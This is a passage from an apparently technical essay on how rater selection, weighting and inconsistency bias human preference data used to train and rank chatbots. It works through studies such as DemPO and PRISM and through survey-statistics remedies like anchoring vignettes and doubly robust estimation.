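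At 8 billion parameters, the soft version beat the unweighted model on 52.0 percent of comparisons (95 percent interval: 50.6 to 53.4). The hard version beat it on 61.8 percent (60.2 to 63.4). The table gives the average number of opponents, out of four, that each model beat. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, which determined the number of passes.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of responses | Passes over the data | Opponents beaten |
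|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft weights | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

### Why did the small panel win?

Better representation alone can't explain why the hard panel did better. In the soft version, the weighted share of women or graduates equals their average share across all the panels in the lottery, so both versions represent the same public. If only representation mattered, the two should have done about equally well.

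Sana, Wu and Wells suggest that the lottery beat the US sample because it protects members of scarce groups and treats similar people alike. But the soft weights come from the same lottery and have both properties in full, and the soft version lost to the US sample. Treating similar people alike also means little after a single draw, when one of them is on the panel and the other is not.

The result may be partly due to luck, because the researchers drew only one panel. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, so they don't account for the chance that another panel would have done worse. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 PRISM raters could produce quite different rankings of models.

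The repeated passes could also explain the results. The ranking in the table follows the number of passes, and the hard panel beats the unweighted model by more than the unweighted model beats the one with no preference training. It would be surprising if a better mix of raters mattered more than preference training itself. Training on fewer votes more times could have taught the model to answer more like an assistant, which would probably help with many of the 75 principles.

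Smaller datasets can produce better models for reasons unrelated to representation. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), reward models trained on a selected 10 percent of the votes outperformed models trained on all of them in over 67.5 percent of cases. But that method selected votes by how hard they were for a model to predict, and difficulty plays no part in the DemPO lottery.

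The researchers checked whether the hard panel's model won because training had changed it more. Its parameters had moved about 15 percent further from their starting point than the unweighted model's. Stopping its training after 2,200 steps instead of 3,538 removed that difference, and it still beat 2.44 opponents on average. This largely rules out the size of the update as the explanation, but 2,200 steps is still about 12 passes over the panel's votes.

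The panel members' nationalities make it even harder to attribute the result to representation. The panel's model did better on an American set of principles than the model trained on data from 230 Americans, although only 56 of the panel's 145 members belonged to PRISM's US study group and 27 belonged to the British one.

The soft version's 52 percent is therefore the better estimate of what weighting achieved, though it is probably a little high. The unweighted model ignores demographics and also gives more weight to raters who made more comparisons, so some of the 2-point gain could come from giving each person an equal say. A fair test of the hard panel would train on several random groups of 145 raters without quotas and on several different panels from the lottery, but the researchers report neither.

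A later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (ICML 2026), adds a second dataset and concludes more cautiously that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". The hard panel gave the strongest result on PRISM, but soft weighting was more competitive where the hard panel would have discarded much better data. If the hard panel's advantage came from representing the public, it should not have depended so much on the dataset.

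### Raters compared with other choices

Reweighting raters can change a model only to the extent that the groups' feedback differs. Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured that difference in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five chatbot responses on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from the same set for all raters, which avoids mistaking differences in topic for differences in taste, a problem that affects PRISM and Arena.

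The researchers then trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven models. They also varied the training method and how they prepared the ratings, for example by reducing the five-point scale to yes or no. GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, scored the results.

| Comparison | Difference between the trained models |
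|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | toxicity 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | emotional awareness 4.9 points higher |
| White raters' instead of Black raters' | emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | toxicity 4.4 points lower |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | toxicity 8.4 points lower |
| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | toxicity 20.3 points lower |
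| DPO instead of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method | toxicity 13.9 points lower |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had even stronger effects than demographics. This is true of the training method and the treatment of disagreement, but the gap between rating scales is about the same size as the gaps between groups. The unanimous ratings also made up a much smaller dataset, because raters disagreed on 85 percent of the responses. But the amount of data doesn't explain everything, because averaging the ratings of each response worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it leaves only one record per response.

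The demographic gaps are differences between models that each learned from one group alone. Weighting changes the mix of raters by much less. Men were 89 percent of the people who answered OpenAssistant's survey. If the effect is proportional to the change in the mix, weighting such a pool to half men and half women would lower toxicity by about 1.4 points (0.39 × 3.5). That is a small change for a very unbalanced pool, although other subjects might divide the groups more than these did.

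### When weights wear off

Importance weights can also lose their effect in large neural networks, a problem that survey estimates don't have. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affected networks early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the network could fit all its training data.

Suppose two raters disagree about the same pair of responses, and the first has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. No model can agree fully with both, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the first rater's choice a probability of two thirds. The weights therefore affect the model however long training lasts. If the two raters instead judge different prompts, a large enough model can push its probability for both choices towards 100 percent, and the weights only affect how quickly it does so.

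In the simulation by Eckman and colleagues, raters gave many conflicting judgments of the same tweets, as in the first case. PRISM and Arena are more like the second case, since raters mostly write their own prompts. Good results from copying judgments of tweets may therefore not carry over to chatbot votes.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reports that weights can be useful when training is short, even though they don't affect where very long training ends up. The soft version of DemPO made only two passes over its data, so its weights probably still had an effect. Discarding people, as the hard panel does, works however long training lasts, because the model never trains on their votes.

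The effect of model size is less clear. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weights affect larger models less. In DemPO, however, the soft version's lead over the unweighted model doubled from 0.038 opponents at 1 billion parameters to 0.076 at 8 billion, possibly because two training passes were too few for the larger model to memorize the votes.

### Weights with other aims

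Most recent work on weighting preference data does not try to represent a population, and some of its methods could work against that aim. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to votes that look like mistakes because they are unlikely under the model's own predictions. In its language model test, which included deliberately reversed votes, the method outperformed DPO training on the correct votes. But at most half of the votes it flagged had really been reversed. Honest votes from a small group with unusual tastes could also look like mistakes, and the method would then reduce the influence that representative weights are meant to increase.

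Whether an unusual vote is a mistake depends on why the developer asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority of their own. A vote that disagrees with the designers is an error if the rater's role is to extend the designers' judgment, but it is a legitimate say in what the model should do if the rater has their own authority.

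*FairPO* (2025) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that divides raters into groups and keeps increasing the weight of whichever group the model currently fits worst. This protects small groups, but the weights don't depend on population shares, so a group that makes up 2 percent of the public could get most of the weight if its votes are hard to predict.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, do correct for selection, but the selection concerns responses rather than raters. They train reward models on actions such as copying an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good line from a casual chat, so a missing copy doesn't mean that the answer was bad. To test their correction, the researchers hid part of three existing datasets and checked how much of the variation in the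 true preferences each reward model could explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every uncopied answer as disliked | 12% | 15% | 55% |
| The same, weighted by the chance of a reaction | 6% | 15% | 59% |
| Their method, which also estimates how many uncopied answers people liked | 31% | 52% | 79% |

Weighting alone hardly helped, because changing how much a record counts doesn't correct a wrong guess about what a missing reaction means. Arena has a similar problem with visitors who leave without voting, since nobody knows whether they were undecided, bored or equally happy with both responses.

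### One model for everyone

Even weights that work perfectly produce a single model, which gives the same range of answers to everyone who types the same prompt. DPO shows what happens to disagreement. Suppose that two responses start out equally likely and that training fits the weighted votes exactly. The formula for DPO then implies

odds that the model writes A instead of B = (weighted votes for A / weighted votes for B)^(1/β).

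Here β is the constant that multiplies the log-ratios, not the β of the tweet simulation. DemPO set it to 0.1, so the exponent is 10. In the earlier 1,000-rater example, weighting by age reduced A's share of the votes from 56 to 50 percent. The unweighted model would choose A over B 92 percent of the time, and the weighted one 50 percent. A modest correction near a tie can therefore change the model a lot. But if weights reduced A's share from 80 to 70 percent, both models would choose A more than 99.9 percent of the time. Real training stops well short of an exact fit, so the actual effects would be smaller.

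In the second case, weighting makes the minority's share of the votes more accurate, but the trained model still almost never gives the answers the minority prefers. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a similar tendency in actual training, where DPO struggled to learn minority preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, write that disagreement "collapses into the majority signal". Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim instead for a model whose answers are proportional to the population's opinions, which requires changing the training objective as well as the weights.

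A single model also has to weigh how strong different people's preferences are. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) imagine three equally common types of people with different tastes in summaries, and assign a number to how much each type values each length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
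| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, and no type likes them much. But type C slightly prefers them to both other lengths, and types A and B each prefer them to their least favorite length. With Bradley–Terry voting, medium gets 50.3 percent of the votes against each other length, so DPO favors medium. The three types already have their correct shares in this example, so weighting the raters would change nothing.

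The choice of responses to compare can matter too. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited votes from a perfectly representative public. So even if a developer weights the raters carefully, the outcome can still depend partly on which responses happen to be in the dataset.

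The researchers also prove that nobody can learn the average value of a response from anonymous votes, however many there are. Two votes from the same person reveal something about how tastes vary between people, and the researchers show that pairing votes this way allows an approximate correction to DPO. In Arena's recent public data, this would work only for people who vote more than once in a session.

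## Why are subjective judgments harder to correct than facts or votes?

In the earlier example with 1,000 raters, weighting by age lowered response A's share of the votes from 56 to 50 percent. Suppose, though, that taste depends only on how enthusiastic a person is about AI, and not on age. Enthusiasts choose A 70 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30 percent of the time. Three quarters of the younger raters and a quarter of the older ones are enthusiasts, which produces exactly the votes in the example. Enthusiasts are much rarer in the population than among the raters.

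| | Enthusiasts among raters | A's share among raters | Enthusiasts in the population | A's true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger half | 75% | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Older half | 25% | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| Both halves, weighted by age | 50% | 50% | 20% | 38% |

The unweighted result was 18 points too high, and weighting by age removed only 6. The estimate for each age group was still wrong, and the two groups appeared to be 20 points apart when they differ by 8. Nothing in the votes would reveal the error. The analyst would see a clear difference between age groups, a perfect match with the census, and a margin of error of about 4 points around the wrong answer.

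Weighting on enthusiasm itself would solve the problem. Enthusiasts are 65 percent of the raters and 20 percent of the population, so each would get a weight of 0.31 and every other rater a weight of 2.29, which would bring A's share to 38 percent. Pollsters can use past vote this way, but few preference datasets record anything comparable.

There is some evidence that attitudes to AI affect how people judge its output. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels an AI system had suggested. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected the suggestions more often, sometimes wrongly, while those who liked AI let more mistakes through. This task had right answers, and attitudes could easily matter more for questions of taste. Over half of the participants never answered the attitude survey, and they behaved much like those who liked AI.

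### How much do demographics explain?

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well raters' characteristics explain their judgments in ten datasets on subjects such as toxicity and irony. Their regression divides the variation in ratings into a part that depends on the rater's characteristics, a part that depends on the text, and a remainder. They ran a similar regression on how Americans voted in 2012. The table shows the results for the 2012 vote and five of the ten datasets.

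| Judgment | Explained by rater's characteristics | Explained by the text | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability of behavior, judged by volunteers | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | 71.9% | not applicable | 28.1% |

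The figure for the presidential vote is so high partly because the survey recorded attitudes and behavior as well as demographics. The toxicity dataset also recorded all three, but they explained only 10.6 percent. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarization has made votes unusually predictable, while judging a hateful tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

None of these datasets asks people to choose between two chatbot answers. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) came a little closer in *Beyond Demographics*, where one of the five tasks was to judge whether conversations with an AI system were safe. They trained a language model on ratings from 2,614 people to predict how a given person would rate a given text. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or a number that identified the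 rater.

When the training data included other ratings by the same person, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. For people absent from the training data, demographics barely improved the predictions. The earlier gain had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, so the model had apparently used the combination to identify individual raters. The test on new people is more relevant to weighting, which also uses the raters in a dataset to draw conclusions about people outside it.

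A person's values seem to be more informative than their demographics. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compared demographics with short written descriptions of each rater's values, and the descriptions contained more useful information in four of five datasets. The exception was a set of opinion survey questions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. But no census counts how many people fit each description of values.

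These studies predict what individuals will say, whereas weighting only has to get the average right. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that their model predicted 5,002 people's toxicity ratings no better when given the raters' real demographic groups than when given randomly shuffled ones. But they note that a group's average can still be a useful starting point, and that they did not study combined ratings.

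A characteristic can explain very little of the variation in individual votes and still bias the average. Suppose two groups are the same size and people overall split evenly between A and B. If the groups' shares for A differ by d, group membership explains d² of the variation in votes, which is 1 percent for a 10-point gap and 4 percent for a 20-point gap. If one group's share of the raters is 30 points too high, these gaps bias the result by 3 and 6 points, enough to reorder closely matched models. These studies are therefore consistent with HUMAINE, where models' ranks shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups.

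The same is true of characteristics that nobody recorded. In the opening example, enthusiasm explains only about 15 percent of the variation in the raters' votes, yet it biases the result by 18 points. Hu and Collier's regressions left between a quarter and 70 percent of the variation unexplained, so a hidden trait could easily explain as much as enthusiasm does. Some of the unexplained variation is probably momentary chance, which doesn't bias the result because it is unrelated to who takes part.

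Demographics might also be irrelevant to a judgment. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each of many scenarios. Their tendency to favor actions that showed a particular trait was about the same in every demographic group. Weighting such data by demographics would change almost nothing, even if the raters were unrepresentative of the public.

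### What do people mean by "better" or "safe"?

If researchers could ask every member of the population, hidden enthusiasm would no longer affect who answers, but other difficulties would remain. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) points out that careful people can label the same item differently because the item is ambiguous, they are unsure, they truly disagree, or several answers are correct. Asking more people does not settle which of these reasons applies.

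People can also interpret the same answer choices differently. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, describe a survey that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in a free election.

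The respondents also judged how much say five fictional people had. All five lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbors supported an opposition candidate who had promised to help and seemed likely to win. Moses could not vote, thought that nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. Survey researchers call such descriptions anchoring vignettes. Because everyone judges the same fictional people, differences in the ratings show that respondents use the answer choices differently.

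The simplest correction ignores the words people chose for themselves and records only where they stand among the fictional people. Someone who reports less say than Moses scores 1, someone level with him scores 2, someone between him and the next person scores 3, and so on up to 11 for someone above Alison. On this scale, the Mexican respondents had more say than the Chinese respondents, forty percent of whom placed themselves below Moses.

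Interviewing every adult in both countries would presumably have produced the same misleading comparison, so no set of weights could have corrected it. The vignettes work only if people judge themselves and the fictional people by the same standard, and if everyone understands the fictional people's situations the same way. King and colleagues add that the quality being measured must exist and have a consistent meaning across cultures.

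Raters of AI output also differ in strictness. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that a fair number of raters gave AI-generated images unusually high or low scores on average. As with harsh voters on Arena, these differences mostly cancel out when people choose between two responses.

Comparing two responses does not help when people choose on different grounds. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking these raters the same question again would not expose the problem, because each could apply their own meaning consistently. Vignettes would not correct it either, because they adjust for how people use the answers and assume that everyone understands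 the question the same way.

People can choose one response over another for many reasons. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorted the preferences behind choices between Arena responses into 21 categories. When 50 people on Prolific picked reasons for such choices, they needed "other reason(s)" only about 8 percent of the time. Even raters who agree may have different reasons. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) gives an example of two people who chose the same label but cited different factors to explain it.

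People may agree more easily on what a response is like than on whether it is better. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of responses, nearly all selected because AI judges had disagreed about them. On individual pairs, agreement about the better response fell as low as 40 percent, while agreement about specific attributes never fell below 58 percent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had few raters and its pairs were hand-picked.

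Raters may choose a response on different grounds, and whether that is a problem depends on what the site wants to know. If it asks which response people prefer, one rater can vote for warmth and another for accuracy, and the weighted share of votes for A still estimates the share of people who would choose it. It is a problem if the site asks which response is safer. Suppose someone asks whether they can mix two medicines. Response A explains the risks accurately and in detail, while response B tells them to ask a pharmacist. Raters who take "safe" to mean accurate choose A, and those who take it to mean cautious choose B.

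If the public is evenly divided between these two meanings but 70 percent of the volunteers think of accuracy, A gets 70 percent of the votes. Perfect weights would correct the 20 points of selection bias and bring A down to 50 percent. But that figure would only show how many people understand the word in each way, because people who share a meaning all agree about which response is safer.

### Would people give the same answer twice?

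Some judgments change within days. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when they had originally called one response "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and some people may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, experts in Search Arena agreed with other people's votes at the same rate, 68 percent. The tasks differ, but some of the disagreement between raters may come from individual raters being inconsistent.

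Random inconsistency alone does limited damage. If a person picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, they choose the same response twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

This equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. If 60 percent of people usually favor A, A would then get 56 percent of the votes (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20). The gap between the models shrinks but their order stays the same, and more votes would make the estimate of the gap more precise.

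Inconsistency does more harm when it pushes many people in the same direction. Suppose 65 percent of the population thinks two responses are equally safe, but the site forces everyone to choose. If 60 percent of them pick the longer response, as do 40 percent of the people with an opinion, the longer response wins with 53 percent (0.65 × 60 + 0.35 × 40). Even a census would then give the wrong winner, because most people with an opinion preferred the shorter response. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) therefore distinguishes all the answers a rater would accept from the one the rater has to give.

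The 65 percent in this example comes from HUMAINE, where raters could declare a tie. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports that they did so 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10 percent for the overall winner. The paper offers two explanations: the models may have become similarly safe, or the quality may be hard to judge in an ordinary conversation. The second seems plausible, since raters chose their own topics, and people who chat about sports or cooking will rarely see a model do anything unsafe.

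Such ties are honest answers, but they leave few decisions to weight. About 24,000 comparisons with 65 percent ties yield roughly 8,400 decisions about trust and safety, or 22 for each pair of models. Older raters also chose ties more often on reasoning and task performance, at 39 percent among those aged 55 and over compared with 32 percent among those aged 18 to 34. The groups that volunteer sites lack may therefore include more people who see no clear difference.

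Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many recorded preferences are not preferences. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related from one time to another. Survey researchers call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference, by contrast, is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It contains some information about the person, but they could have answered differently in a different setting.

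To look for both, the researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts and responses in PRISM that the same person had scored twice. In 20 percent of the pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. (They also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the pairs, or the median leaves out raters who were always consistent.)

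The researchers then classified 44 cases in which a person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt inconsistently. One person had given the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because a greeting gives people nothing to have an opinion about, and they put 25 of the 44 cases in this category. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

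This evidence probably overstates how unstable choices between replies are. PRISM's raters scored up to four replies at once, so the same greeting could deserve a high score beside three bad replies and a low one beside three good ones. A person's scores can therefore change without any change in which reply they like better. The 44 cases also can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

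The pattern is more worrying in the second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful overall, so their inconsistency was not just noise around the same average.

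Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Part of this figure is probably due to chance, because removing any large group would have flipped some close verdicts. The 13-point shift in average ratings reported in the paper's abstract is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, not the effect of the removal. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points if the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings.

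Demographic weights can't correct for this inconsistency, because raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether this improves a trained model. Doing so would also change whom the data represent. If the target is all adults, it includes people without firm views, and excluding them here would make the public look more worried about harm than it is.

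In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people on Prolific chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not report the switch in 91 percent of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

The result suggests that people's explanations are a poor guide to why they voted as they did, but it is much weaker evidence that their votes were arbitrary. The switch took place after participants had chosen, when they could no longer see both responses, and some may have noticed it but said nothing. Their choices also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, so many pairs were probably close to a tie, and a switch between two answers of similar quality is easy to miss.

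Some judgments are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning, and the average change was at most a third of a point. People seem to describe two texts more consistently than they decide which one is better.

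Working conditions might also affect people's choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change which responses raters favor. If many raters worked under the same conditions, the shift would not average out. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

### Preferences have no election day

Facts and votes can be checked against outside evidence. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to King and colleagues' method, notes that public records can confirm whether people voted and that medical tests can check what they report about their health.

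If the opening example had been an election, a pollster who predicted 50 percent for a candidate who then got 38 would have learned of the error on election night and could have started looking for the missing variable. A leaderboard with the same 12-point error could publish it for years. Its operators could add weights for education, gender and country and see the result move by a point or two, but they couldn't tell whether it had moved in the right direction.

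A good random sample of the public would show how the volunteers differ from everyone else. It would be a weaker standard than an election result, though, because its members would also disagree about what "safe" means and sometimes change their minds within days.

What to measure is least clear for people who don't use chatbots, who make up about half of US adults. They can read two responses and pick one, but if people construct some preferences on the spot, a newcomer's first reaction may depend on whatever stands out, such as a friendly tone or length. There is little direct evidence on how non-users' judgments develop. Experience does seem to change the judgments of people who already use chatbots, since Chen and colleagues found that returning voters on Arena became harsher over time.

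Suppose response A wins 60 percent of current users' votes, and current users are 49 percent of adults. Non-users choose A 40 percent of the time when they first see the two responses, and 55 percent after a month of using chatbots. A's share among all adults is then 49.8 percent on the first day (0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 40) and 57.5 percent a month later (0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 55). Both figures are unbiased, because each correctly describes what all adults would choose at that time.

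Many voters are also undecided a month before an election, but the law sets the day on which their choice counts. Anyone who wants preference data to represent non-users has to decide when to measure their opinions. A company that wants to win new customers could reasonably use first reactions. For a school or health service about to give everyone a chatbot, opinions after a few months of use would be more relevant, but by then those people are no longer non-users.

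## What can be done when weighting is not enough?

In the example with hidden enthusiasm for AI, weighting by age left response A at 50 percent, although its true share was 38 percent. The most reliable remedy is to survey some of the people who never took part.

### A small random sample of the public

Suppose a survey firm draws 400 adults at random and shows them the same two responses. If they all answer, the estimate will be right on average, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. This estimate is slightly less precise than the one from the 1,000 volunteers, but it will nearly always show that 50 percent is too high.

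The analyst can then drop the volunteers or average the two estimates. The best share for the volunteers' estimate in that average is

R / (R + V + bias²),

where R is the variance of the random sample's estimate and V the variance of the volunteers' estimate. With a bias of 12 points, the volunteers should count for only 4 percent. With a bias of 2 points, they should count for 43 percent, and including them cuts the typical error from 2.4 to 1.8 points. But the analyst knows the bias only from the gap between the two estimates, which has a margin of error of about 6 points. A sample of 400 can therefore catch a large bias but can't tell a bias of 2 points from none.

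A leaderboard needs more people because it compares many models. If 2,000 people each judge five of HUMAINE's 378 pairs of models, each pair gets only about 26 votes, but each model appears about 700 times. The margin of error for a model's average win rate is roughly 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect that volunteers greatly overrate models that write in lists, but not to rank models with similar win rates.

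Many of the people drawn will ignore the invitation letter. Bailey (2024), in *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse*, calls this "random contact" rather than random sampling, and argues that the error then depends on the response rate rather than on the size of the population. That holds for a given ρ, the correlation between taking part and the judgment. But if A's supporters are 1.4 times as likely to answer the letter, A gets 58 percent from an evenly divided public, the same as on a volunteer site. The advantage of a letter is that people have fewer chances to select themselves, because they don't have to hear about a leaderboard, enjoy testing chatbots or keep coming back.

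### Combining two models

Volunteers can also be useful when the random sample has judged no responses, as long as the same characteristics are recorded for both groups. For this case, *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) combines a model that predicts a person's judgment from their characteristics with one that estimates each volunteer's chance of taking part.

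The analyst fits the first model to the volunteers' votes, uses it to predict the judgment of everyone in the random sample, and averages the predictions. The analyst then checks how far the predictions were off for the volunteers themselves, weights those errors by one divided by each volunteer's chance of taking part, and adds the weighted average error to the first figure:

estimate = Σ(d × m) / Σd + Σ[w × (y − m)] / Σw.

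The first term covers the random sample, where d is a person's survey weight and m is the predicted judgment. The second term covers the volunteers, where w is one divided by the estimated chance of taking part and y is the actual vote.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 800 younger and 200 older volunteers, assuming for now that only age matters. A gets 56 percent of the volunteers' votes, but its true share is 50 percent.

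| Predictions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by age | by age | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 56% for everyone | by age | 56% | −6 | 50% |
| by age | equal | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 56% for everyone | equal | 56% | 0 | 56% |

If the predictions are right, the volunteers' errors average zero within each age group, so their weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the volunteers' weighted average error matches the predictions' average error across the whole population, so adding it to the estimate cancels the mistake. The estimate is therefore consistent (it approaches the truth as both samples grow) if either the predictions or the weights are right. Statisticians call this double robustness.

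Hidden enthusiasm makes both models wrong at the same time. The analyst would see the first row of the table, where errors average zero among the volunteers of each age, and would report 50 percent when the true figure was 38 percent. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that selection is ignorable and that everyone has some chance of taking part. They also assume that one person's decision to take part doesn't depend on another's, which is doubtful for a site that people recommend to friends.

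Their simulation, in which these conditions held, was run 10,000 times, each time drawing 500 volunteers and a reference sample of 1,000 from an artificial population of 20,000. The volunteers' plain average was 28 percent too high. When one model left out an important characteristic, an estimate that relied on that model alone was about 24.5 percent too high, while the doubly robust estimate was off by less than 0.2 percent. But the other model always included the missing characteristic, and an analyst who never asked raters about their enthusiasm for AI can't include it in either model.

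The simulation also exposed a common mistake. Some analysts merge the volunteers with the reference sample, estimate each person's probability of being a volunteer in the merged data, and weight by one divided by that probability. This left the average 14 to 17 percent too high even with all the right characteristics. In the age example, with a reference sample of 1,000, it would give younger people 65 percent of the weight instead of 50. (The ratio of two probabilities that Mercer and colleagues used avoids this.)

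Chen and colleagues then applied their method to 9,301 people from nine opt-in samples that the Pew Research Center had collected in 2015. When they used a basic set of characteristics, the estimates from weighting alone, prediction alone and the doubly robust method nearly agreed, which they took as a sign that the models fit reasonably well. But when they added characteristics from a government survey, including whether people did volunteer work, the estimates of participation in school groups and service organizations fell significantly. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that no relevant characteristic is missing, because they all use the same characteristics. Chen and colleagues' method is still in use, and *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025), which Li and Wu co-wrote, builds on it.

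### Making participation an experiment

A site that can't afford a random sample can test whether its more reluctant users judge differently by giving a randomly chosen half of its users a stronger reason to take part, such as a payment. Bailey (2024), in *Randomized Response Instruments*, explains that the incentive should affect whether people respond but not what they answer. If taking part is unrelated to taste, respondents in both halves should vote alike.

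Suppose that the site offers payment to a random half of its users. Without the offer, 20 percent take part and choose A 60 percent of the time. With it, 40 percent take part and choose A 57 percent of the time. Because the split is random, both halves have the same tastes on average. If the offer put nobody off, the people who took part only because of it chose A 54 percent of the time, since (0.4 × 57 − 0.2 × 60) / 0.2 = 54. A's share is presumably lower still among the 60 percent who refused even when offered money.

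Estimating how much lower requires a model. One based on Bailey's approach is

log-odds of taking part = base level + effect of payment + effect of preferring A.

Under this formula, the figures above give A a 48 percent share among all users, so A would lose overall despite winning in both halves. But the calculation magnifies small errors. If the paid half had chosen A 58 percent of the time instead of 57, the estimate would be 52 percent. Measuring the paid half's share to within 1 point takes about 9,400 paid raters.

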